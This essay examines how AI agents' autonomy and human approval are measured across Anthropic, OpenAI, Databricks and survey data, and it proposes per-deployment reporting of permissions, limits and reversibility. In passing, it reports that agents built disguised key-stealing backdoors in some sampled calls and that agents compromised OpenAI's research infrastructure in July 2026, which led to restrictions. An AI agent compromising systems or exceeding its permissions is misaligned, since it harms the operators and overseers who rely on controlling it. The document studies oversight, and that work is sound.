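Anthropic can't see the agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and determines when to involve a person. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting this code without running the agent. An inspector might find an approval step that the API records miss, but only if the agent's owner hands over the code.

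A single job may also reach Anthropic as several requests that the company can't reliably link into one session, such as when the bot looks up an order, checks the returns policy and then pays. Anthropic has fuller records for Claude Code because it is the company's own product. Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end and see whether the user turned on auto-approve or interrupted the agent. It still can't see whether a colleague reviews the code afterwards or whether anyone ever uses it.

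### A sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy counts individual actions because the company couldn't reconstruct whole agents from API traffic. The study defines agents broadly enough that every tool call is an agent's action, so the researchers could randomly sample 998,481 calls from thousands of customers without knowing how those customers had built their systems. The drawback is that a chatbot's single web search counts the same as one step of an agent's all-night run.

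For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the calls themselves. A Claude model read each one, along with the instructions and conversation that led to it, and graded it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic left the grades in between to Claude's judgement, so it treats the scores as a way of comparing actions and not as exact measurements. It then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged their grades. Some of the clusters at the extremes are:

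| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Building disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

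The autonomy grade measures how much an agent decides for itself what to do next, not how much authority it has. An agent that sends meeting reminders scores 7.6, while one that releases bug fixes scores 4.8, although a bad release could take down a company's website. Neither score shows whether anyone had to approve the action. An agent that follows precise orders to pay a bill would get a low grade even if it paid without asking for approval.

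The risk grades are rough too. Claude rated cryptocurrency trading as less risky than displaying medical records, perhaps because many of the trades looked simulated or small. Anthropic can't determine whether any of them took place. It also believes that many of the data thefts were tests of how a model behaves when asked to do something harmful. Tests that look like real work make agents that are both high-risk and highly autonomous appear more common than they are among working agents. Anthropic's privacy rules have the opposite effect, because they exclude any cluster with too few calls or customers. An unusually dangerous agent run by a single company wouldn't appear in the results.

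According to Claude's classifications, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be in the loop "in some way" for 73% of calls.

Having a human in the loop "in some way" is a much weaker condition than approval. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was only moderating or analysing text that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. That is correct for involvement visible in the records, but employees may also review actions inside the customer's systems, where Anthropic can't see them. Nobody knows whether these unseen reviews outweigh the labelling errors, so the 73% could be too high or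 too low. The safest reading is that the records contain no sign of a person taking part in at least about a quarter of the calls.

The study comes closest to measuring consequential action without approval, the narrowest of the five counts, if one combines two of its results. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, but the headline figures don't show how many of those had no human in the loop. If people were involved in them as often as in other calls, around 2,200 had no human in the loop, or about one in 460 of all calls. The true number could be anywhere from zero to about 8,000. Judging calls one at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Reading a customer list, saving it to a file and uploading the file could each look harmless alone.

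People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise less closely.

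Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Programmers can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails, so the low rate of irreversible actions may be due more to the nature of programming than to the agents. If all the irreversible calls came from other fields, the rate there would be about 1.6%, twice the published figure. Anthropic expects both risk and autonomy to rise as agents spread to other fields. It notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of work.

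### Auto-approval and interruption

Claude Code's records include the user's permission settings, which API records lack. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

These experienced users used Claude Code unusually heavily. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Some may have been inclined to trust the agent from the start, so the rise could partly reflect who keeps using Claude Code this heavily, as well as growing trust. Anthropic adds that some people may have disliked the default setting all along and taken a while to change it.

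More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude starts working until it stops, which is usually less than a minute.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible for programming. A programmer who uses auto-approve and waits for the finished change can run the tests and read it as a whole, and so may well catch more mistakes than one who approves ten edits one by one, seeing each in isolation.

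Still, the interruption figures are weak evidence of this, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input however closely they watched the agent.

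The interruption rates also combine sessions with and without auto-approve. Suppose auto-approved sessions made up 40% of experienced users' turns and were never interrupted. If these users interrupted 15% of their other turns, their average would still be 9%. Experienced users as a group would then look more watchful, even though they never interrupted the agents with the most freedom.

Researchers could test whether auto-approval reduces oversight by following the same users before and after they turn it on, on tasks of similar difficulty. A rise in the share of mistakes that reach released code would be good evidence that it does. So would a fall in the time users take to accept large changes, because users who accept them within seconds can't have read them in full. Anthropic's study doesn't measure the share of mistakes or the time users take to accept large changes.

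Newer evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that there are limits to supervising agents by watching them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. People who can't read all the output have to choose what to check, and an interruption rate doesn't measure how well they choose.

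Companies also have a reason to cut back on approvals. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Removing an approval step speeds up the work immediately, while the downside may appear only when something goes wrong.

Anthropic concludes from its study that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down, and the study does not compare the harm done with and without approval. The conclusion may be right for code that someone will test before release, but it is much less convincing for the shop's refund bot, which can pay the wrong customer before anyone can stop it.

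### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or the agent. The sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

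Each user message triggered about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users kept control of execution and about 16 when it controlled the planning. In a typical session, messages from users who knew their subject well triggered 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices, so a longer chain of actions can come from clearer instructions rather than neglect.

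An agent can make a decision without having permission to carry it out. Under the default settings, Claude might choose a command and then wait for the user's consent. This would count as the agent's decision even though the user could have refused, so the agent's 80% share of execution decisions doesn't mean that 80% of its actions went unapproved. Conversely, a user who tells the agent to clear out old customer records has made the planning decision, but with auto-approve on, nobody may check which records the agent deletes.

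The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule has more freedom than one whose user is at the keyboard, so the published figures probably understate how much Claude Code does alone.

In 2026 Anthropic also let outside researchers design their own studies of Claude's usage records, and its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarizes the first results. Researchers at Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May on Claude.ai, the chat product. In over half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

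This is compatible with the finding that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, because the two studies measure different things. Somebody who asks Claude how to contest a will has given it a consequential task, but Claude only writes text. The Stanford researchers also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted the output before using it. People trusted Claude with important subjects but kept most of the authority themselves. The results can't be applied directly to firms' agents, because the sample contained no business-plan customers or API traffic.

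All these studies rely on a Claude model to label the records, and the labels can be systematically wrong. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) warns in its appendix that a model forced to answer a question about every conversation will answer even without evidence. For example, when asked about attitudes to running, the model might label someone as disliking it because they asked for book recommendations. When the question concerns harm, the model's descriptions sometimes assume the worst. Anthropic withheld one set of results from researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading categories. Outsiders have little chance of catching such errors because they cannot read the conversations.

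### The automation share

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its September 2025 edition reported that 77% of API transcripts showed "automation" and 12% showed "augmentation", while the split on Claude.ai was nearly even. Most API customers are businesses, but the 77% doesn't measure how much authority they delegate, so it doesn't show that firms let AI do most of this work alone.

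The Index sorts transcripts by how the user and Claude divide the work. It counts a transcript as automation if the user hands over a whole task with little discussion, or only passes back feedback as Claude works. Augmentation covers learning about a subject, improving a piece of work together, and asking Claude to check something the user has done.

None of these categories depends on what happens to the result. Suppose two companies each send Claude 10,000 invoices and ask for the amount due on each. At one, an accountant checks the amounts before paying. At the other, the payment system uses them directly. Both count as automation because both handed over a whole task, but only the second lets AI determine payments without a check. The measure can also miss an agent's authority. A programmer who spends an afternoon refining a program with Claude Code would count under augmentation, even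 if the agent ran hundreds of commands on auto-approve.

The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated because there is no back-and-forth, but leaves Claude very little to decide. It therefore added a separate grade for AI autonomy, from 1 to 5. Claude.ai users gave the model more autonomy on average than API customers did, although API traffic was far more automated. A higher automation share evidently doesn't imply that the model makes more decisions, let alone that it has more permission to act.

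The API figure may also be too high because API requests arrive with nothing linking them to earlier ones. The researchers therefore analysed each request and its reply as an isolated pair, which could make a long collaboration look like a series of separate instructions.

The automated share of API traffic was still about three-quarters in data from November 2025, and in 64% of interactions Claude carried out a single instruction. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition, then reported that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" by February. The fall could simply reflect a change in the mix of traffic, because by then Claude Code, which splits coding work into many small requests, made up a large share of the API sample. It therefore does not establish that firms had taken back control. Anthropic had also changed the model that did the classifying between the September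 and January editions, although it says such changes usually have modest effects.

The March edition complicates the finding that experienced users delegate more. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were less likely to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them with the model. Together with the Claude Code results, this suggests that experienced users may discuss the work more but approve fewer individual steps. But the two sets of results cover different people, so the difference may also come from the kind of work they do.

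In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy than conversations in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kinds of output. For example, producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with one prompt in Claude Code.

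Most of the gap remained when the researchers held the model constant. Among sessions that used a Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This is good evidence for Feng, McDonald and Zhang's view that autonomy depends on design as well as capability, since the same family of models had more freedom in one product than in another. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the Index since 26 June.

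### Databricks and its customers

Databricks sells software for storing and analysing data and building AI systems. Its *State of AI Agents* (2026) draws on the activity of more than 20,000 customer organizations, including over 60% of the Fortune 500, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. The report's best-known finding is that use of multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together, grew by 327% in four months.

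The growth started from a very low base. Databricks launched Supervisor Agent, the product behind the figure, in July 2025 and measured its use until October. It reports the growth rate but not the number of customers. If 100 customers had used the product at the start, 427 would have been using it at the end, which would be a successful launch but only about 2% of Databricks' 20,000 customers. By October, Supervisor Agent accounted for 37% of the use of the company's agent-building tools. Another 31% was for extracting information from documents into tables, which doesn't require an agent to act on anything. The data don't show whether any of these systems acted without approval.

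Databricks also says that AI agents create 80% of the databases on Neon, a database service it bought, up from 0.1% two years earlier. The figure doesn't cover the databases of Databricks' 20,000 customers or of companies in general. Agents also create 97% of Neon's database branches, which are isolated copies for testing and development. These agents are clearly acting, since they set up working systems, but most of what they make is disposable, like the project copy in the example of the coding agent left overnight. A single app-building tool that is open to anyone could create thousands of databases that are used only once.

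A third figure circulates as Databricks data but comes from an MIT Technology Review report that the company cites in its introduction. That report found that 19% of organizations had deployed AI agents, mostly to a limited extent. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) misreported this as 19% of "audited organizations" deploying agents at scale, though it correctly warned that Databricks' customers don't represent businesses as a whole.

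### Whose agents the records describe

Anthropic's records cover only Claude, which programmers use heavily, and agents built on other companies' models may do different work under different controls. The Index's API data also leave out use of Claude through other companies' cloud services. The autonomy study's data date from late 2025 and early 2026 and are already close to a year old.

Sampling by tool call also gives the busiest agents the most weight. Suppose that 99 shops each have an unsupervised refund bot that makes ten tool calls a day, while one software company's agents make 9,010 calls a day under close supervision. A random sample of calls would show a person involved in about 90% of them, even though 99 of the 100 firms had no supervision. If the shops supervised their bots and the software company did not, the sample would instead understate how many firms supervise their agents.

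The 73% therefore can't be compared with the surveys' percentages of firms, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the financial regulators' finding that 22% of firms had agents acting with conditional autonomy. To produce a comparable figure, a provider would have to group its records by customer and report the share of customers whose agents acted without a person. Anthropic's study reports shares of calls, and Databricks counts customers but not approvals.

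## How quickly delegation is growing

Delegation to AI agents can grow because more firms use agents, each firm's agents do more work, or people check fewer of the agents' actions. Each of these can happen without the others. When a shop installs a refund bot as its first agent, the number of firms using agents rises by one. A busy December gives the bot more work, and raising its approval limit from $50 to $200 means an employee checks fewer of its refunds.

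Researchers can measure growth only by asking the same question at different times, which rules out many popular comparisons. The Census Bureau changed its wording in November 2025, so Poleg's *Firms using AI* plots the two wordings as separate lines to keep readers from mistaking the jump for growth in adoption. KPMG's quarterly figures are also too unstable to compare. Other figures, such as Anthropic's report that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, exist for only one date and can't show a trend.

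### More firms using agents

Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of large organizations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, while the share of smaller ones stayed almost flat. Among smaller organizations, the share piloting agents rose from 14% to 18% and the share still experimenting fell from 23% to 19%. Among large organizations, the share experimenting fell from 25% to 16% and the share piloting barely changed. Smaller organizations may be following the large ones one stage behind, in which case more of them should be scaling agents in 2027. But pilots can stall, and a four-point change in samples of this size is only slightly larger than chance could produce.

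In the Census Bureau's data, by contrast, small firms account for much of the recent growth in AI use. Both findings could be right if small firms are mostly adopting chatbots and writing tools. The two surveys also define small firms very differently.

Coding agents have spread faster. Daniel Vaughan's *Agentic Very Much* (2026) describes a study by Robbes, Matricon and colleagues of new projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The share with signs of a coding agent was more than twice what the same researchers had found six months earlier, and their method still misses a good deal of agent activity. This is good evidence that programmers are taking up agents quickly, but it doesn't show how many employers are, since one enthusiast can create dozens of projects.

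### More work for each user's agents

No source tracks how much work each firm's agents do, but OpenAI has published figures per user. Usage records analysed in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) show that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. This growth includes both new customers and new users at existing customers, so it doesn't show how much more work each user's agents do.

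Running time is more useful for that purpose. It adds up the time that all of a person's agents spend working, so two agents running for an hour count as two hours. Johnston and colleagues compare three groups:

| Measure, spring 2026 | Business accounts | Personal accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | 17.3% | Under 1% | Almost all |
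| Codex's share of the text generated in Codex and ChatGPT | 63.3% | 16.5% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 67.4% | 63.9% | 10.7% |
| Growth in daily running time at the 99th percentile | About 25% | About 50% | Nearly 88% |

The last row describes people who use Codex more than 99% of others in their group do. For OpenAI's staff, the growth took about two months. Among business customers, even the heaviest users increased their use much more slowly, and the typical user ran Codex only intermittently. Codex use therefore grew largely because the number of users rose fivefold, and much less because each person's agents worked longer.

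The tasks also got larger, at least on personal accounts. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users sent Codex at least one request that an AI classifier estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Heavier use alone would raise this figure, because people who send more requests are more likely to send at least one large one. But if the mix of requests had stayed the same, each user would have had to send about 14 times as many to produce the whole increase, so some of the growth probably reflects a change in what people delegate.

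None of these figures measures what agents are allowed to do without approval. A user can give an agent a day's work and still approve every command, and about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool.

### Fewer checks on each action

Anthropic's records of Claude Code come closest to measuring human checks on agents over time, though they mostly cover programmers. A turn is a stretch in which Claude works without stopping. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in early October 2025 to 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

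A small group of users can make the longest turns longer without affecting the median. Suppose programmers run 100,000 turns in a week. The threshold for the longest 0.1% is roughly the length of the hundredth-longest turn. If a few dozen enthusiasts stretch 150 of their turns from 20 minutes to 50, the threshold rises to 50 minutes and the median stays the same.

The threshold can also fall without anyone delegating less. If newcomers add another 100,000 turns, all of them short, the threshold becomes roughly the 200th-longest turn, which is no longer among the enthusiasts' 150. This may explain the slip, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work. Newcomers' short turns could also hide growth at the median if experienced users were lengthening theirs. Only a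 study that followed the same users over time could separate these effects.

Turn length is also a rough measure of how closely people check an agent's work. A turn might last 45 minutes because the agent ran hundreds of commands on auto-approve, or because it ran three commands and waited for a slow test. Turns get shorter when models are faster or when agents split work among several helpers.

Human interventions are a more direct measure of delegation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, a drop of about 40%. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own classification. This suggests that employees stepped in less because the agent needed less correction. But the change in interventions per action depends on session length. If sessions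 became longer, interventions per action fell by more than 40%, and if sessions became shorter, the rate may not have fallen at all.

Experienced users auto-approve more than newcomers do, but that difference is not a trend over time. When a product gains many newcomers, the overall share of auto-approved sessions could fall even if every user gradually auto-approves more often.

### Inside OpenAI

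AI companies delegate more to agents than almost anyone, and OpenAI has published repeated measurements of its own researchers' use of them. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, agents in the company's research organization worked fewer total hours than people did until June. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

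OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. Some of that fourfold rise could come from more expensive models, since the figure measures dollars rather than work. Agents also completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October without human assistance, up from 23% in March.

The doubling is among the best evidence that agents can work with fewer interventions, because it applies one measure to one group of people. But researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. The figure also doesn't measure how often people skipped checking the work, because an agent may finish a task without help and still have its work checked afterwards.

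Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Longer tasks needed more supervision. In the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

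OpenAI is a poor guide to how fast other firms will delegate work to AI, mainly because of cost. Its staff have no limit on their AI use. A researcher who used $2,400 of AI every working day would use about $600,000 in a year, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. One in five McKinsey respondents said operating costs had already constrained their organization's use of AI.

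Still, work habits can shift quickly when a company pushes for change. Johnston and colleagues found that in OpenAI departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April. It then reached 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort that included training sessions. They also found that OpenAI's usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organizations in mid-2026, so firms that can afford similar usage may trail OpenAI by less than a year.

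### The deployment overhang argument

Anthropic argues, based on three pieces of evidence, that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If this is right, delegation could grow quickly without better models, because firms would only have to relax their controls.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly. Anthropic reasons that if better models had been the cause, turn length should have jumped with each release. The smooth rise does suggest that users' habits mattered, but it doesn't rule out better models. Users don't all switch to a new model on the day it appears, and they need time to find out what it can do. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a small jump.

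Anthropic's own staff also intervened less as Claude succeeded more. However, Anthropic released better models during those months, so autonomy and capability could have risen together. An overhang exists only if autonomy lags behind capability, and these figures don't show that.

Finally, Anthropic compares its turn lengths with results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on self-contained software tasks, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours, while the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes or more.

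Five hours is how long a person would take, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so speed alone could explain the gap for the longest turns. A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work, and METR's agents score worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures aren't directly comparable, but still concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle.

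The gap at the median is far larger, but most of it probably isn't due to withheld authority. A programmer who wants a spelling mistake corrected will ask for a 45-second job however much they trust the agent, because the job is small.

Models have improved a great deal since that comparison. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly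 every 3.6 months. A working week is about eight times the figure for Opus 4.5, although METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests. Anthropic's published turn lengths stop in February 2026, so they can't show whether users have kept pace.

The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A firm that keeps a person in charge of choosing what to work on may be responding sensibly to a real weakness, in which case its caution isn't overhang.

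OpenAI's figures are better evidence of unused capacity than Anthropic's. OpenAI's staff use the same product as its business customers, but they rely on it far more heavily and run many more agents at once. Johnston and colleagues point out that if adoption depended only on what models can do, use should be similar wherever the same model is available. So some unused capacity seems to exist outside OpenAI. But handling autonomy has to mean more than finishing tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at a growing share of their work through July, the month the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Nobody has yet measured how much autonomy firms could add without increasing harm.

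### Do firms' plans predict what they do?

Surveys often ask firms what they will do with agents in the next year. If those answers were reliable, they would give an early sign of growth. The best test so far concerns AI use in general. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the AI use that firms told the Census Bureau they expected in six months with the use they reported six months later.

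*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper described by TechInformed, compares firms' expected AI use with their later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. For a while after that, use grew faster than firms expected. Expectations were close to outcomes by the fourth quarter of 2025, when just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in professional services and finance, which use AI heavily, still underestimated how much their use would grow.

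The match is a little less impressive than it sounds because it compares totals. If 5% of firms planned to start and didn't, and another 5% started without planning to, the total would be exactly right even though 10% of firms had been wrong. The Census Bureau surveys each business several times over a year, so researchers could check for this by comparing each firm's plan with its later answer.

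Firms were much worse at predicting changes to their workforce. In 2026, only 14% of McKinsey's respondents reported AI-related job cuts, although 32% had expected them a year earlier. Firms also overestimated job growth, with 13% expecting AI to add jobs and 8% reporting that it did. While 43% had expected little or no change, 66% reported it. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%.

The difference is probably due to how hard each change is to make. A firm can start using AI when one employee opens an account, or when a supplier adds a feature to software the firm already has. Cutting jobs requires a decision by senior managers, and often negotiation and money. Delegating authority to agents can resemble either. A programmer can turn on auto-approve in a few seconds without telling anyone, so firms may underestimate how much their staff will delegate. Letting an agent pay suppliers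 usually involves finance, security and legal teams, so those plans seem more likely to be delayed.

Forecasts of what models can do, by contrast, have recently been too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By November it was about a working week. Organizations evidently change more slowly than models improve, so a forecast of delegation that follows the METR trend would probably overestimate how quickly large companies will delegate their more consequential decisions.

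### Firms that took authority back

Growth figures can hide withdrawals. If ten companies extend their agents and four restrict theirs, a survey that asks only whether companies are scaling agents may show a net increase of six. McKinsey could estimate withdrawals by counting how many of the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026 worked for organizations that had moved back a stage.

In a widely quoted forecast, Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong in live use. Demotion means moving an agent down a four-level scale, on which agents observe, advise, act with approval for every action, or act autonomously within set limits. Gartner's announcement gives no survey or calculation to support the 40%.

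The forecast also requires at least 40% of enterprises to have let an agent act without approval by then, since an enterprise can demote an autonomous agent only if it has one. In Gartner's 2025 survey, only 15% of organizations were considering fully autonomous agents. Gartner's new top level of autonomy is easier to reach than full autonomy, because people still review exceptions and logs, but delegation would probably still have to spread quickly for the forecast to come true.

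On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which runs programs in separate compartments. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some of these measures restricted the company's researchers as much as its agents, but overall they gave agents less room to act.

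On 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI imposed a second restriction, requiring researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The other models already had a larger allocation, so this increase made up for about 85% of the decline. Total experimentation hardly changed, since researchers had moved much of their work to models that the new rules didn't cover.

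## What a credible measure of delegated authority would record

OpenAI could describe the effect of its August restriction because it tracks which models its researchers run and how much computing power they use. Most firms publish nothing comparable, so an outsider can't tell whether a company that "uses agents" lets them do anything important alone. A measure of delegated authority should record what an agent may do without a person's approval, how often it does so, and whether the firm can undo the result.

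### What to record

Because authority can vary within a single firm, as interviewees told *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, the best unit to measure is the deployment, meaning one agent set up for one job with one set of permissions. Six facts about each deployment would answer the three questions:

1. Permitted actions: what the agent may do, such as paying money, changing records, sending messages or running code.
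2. Approval rule: which of those actions need a person's consent first.
3. Limits: how much the agent may spend and which data it may reach, both per action and in total.
4. Reversibility: whether the firm can undo each type of action, and at what cost.
5. Unattended actions per week: how many actions of each type the agent took without prior consent.
6. Stopping: who can halt the agent, and how quickly.

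*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control agents' permissions, lists seven requirements, including aggregate limits, such as a daily cap on refunds, and permissions that expire and can be revoked.

For coding agents, even a deployment may be too broad a unit, because each programmer can choose different settings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which developers rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. The share giving high autonomy ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing, but ratings differed much more between developers than between activities. A firm could therefore report how many of its programmers use each approval setting, since one typical setting might describe few of them.

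Some firms would have to work these facts out for the first time. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) argues that companies bury decisions about authority in prompts, tool definitions and software settings, and proposes a written delegation policy that sets out an agent's authority in tiers. A firm with such a policy could use it to fill in most of the first four items.

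### An invented firm

Suppose the shop with the refund bot has 200 employees, ten of them programmers. The refund agent is still in a trial covering customers in one country. All ten programmers use a coding agent every day.

| | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Look up orders, pay refunds, email customers | Edit files and run commands in an isolated copy of the shop's software |
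| Approval rule | An employee approves refunds above $50 | A programmer approves each release to the live website, but nothing before that |
| Limits | $50 per refund without approval, $2,000 a day in total | No access to customer data or the live website |
| Reversibility | Almost none for refunds and emails | Complete, by deleting the copy |
| Unattended actions per week | 600 look-ups, 600 refunds averaging $20, 600 emails | 18,200 edits and commands |
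| Who can stop it | The customer-service manager, on weekdays from 9 to 5 | Each programmer, at any time |

The items are most informative when read together. If a fault at 5 p.m. on a Friday made the refund agent start paying everyone who complained, the manager would not be there to stop it until Monday morning. The daily cap resets at midnight, so the agent could have paid out between $6,000 and $8,000 by the time the manager returned, depending on how much of Friday's allowance remained.

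Three common survey questions would give a poor picture of this shop. It would answer yes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use, but that answer would not show what either agent is allowed to do.

McKinsey asks whether an organization is scaling agents. The shop would report scaling in software engineering, where every programmer has the coding agent, and only a pilot in customer service. If it dropped the coding agent, it would fall from "scaling" to "piloting", although all the payments and emails it can't take back would continue.

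DSIT asks how much human input or checking AI output receives. The manager could truthfully answer "significant", because programmers review every release and an employee approves every large refund. That answer would leave out the $12,000 a week that the refund agent pays out without anyone's approval.

Counting actions without separating them by type would be no better. The two agents take 20,000 unattended actions a week. Switching off the refund agent would cut that total by only 9%, but it would end all of the shop's irreversible unattended actions.

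### Four ways to collect the data

Researchers could ask firms, study AI providers' records, read the logs that firms keep themselves, or inspect the code that runs an agent.

| Method | Permissions and approval rules | Unattended actions | Firms it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | As the respondent understands them | A rough estimate | Any firm, through a random sample |
| Provider's logs | Only what reaches the provider | Counts by type, but no view of approvals inside the customer's systems | One provider's customers |
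| Company's audit logs | Who authorized each action, if the log includes it | An exact count | Firms that keep good logs and agree to share them |
| Code inspection | The rules as the programmers wrote them | None | Open-source projects and firms that hand over their code |

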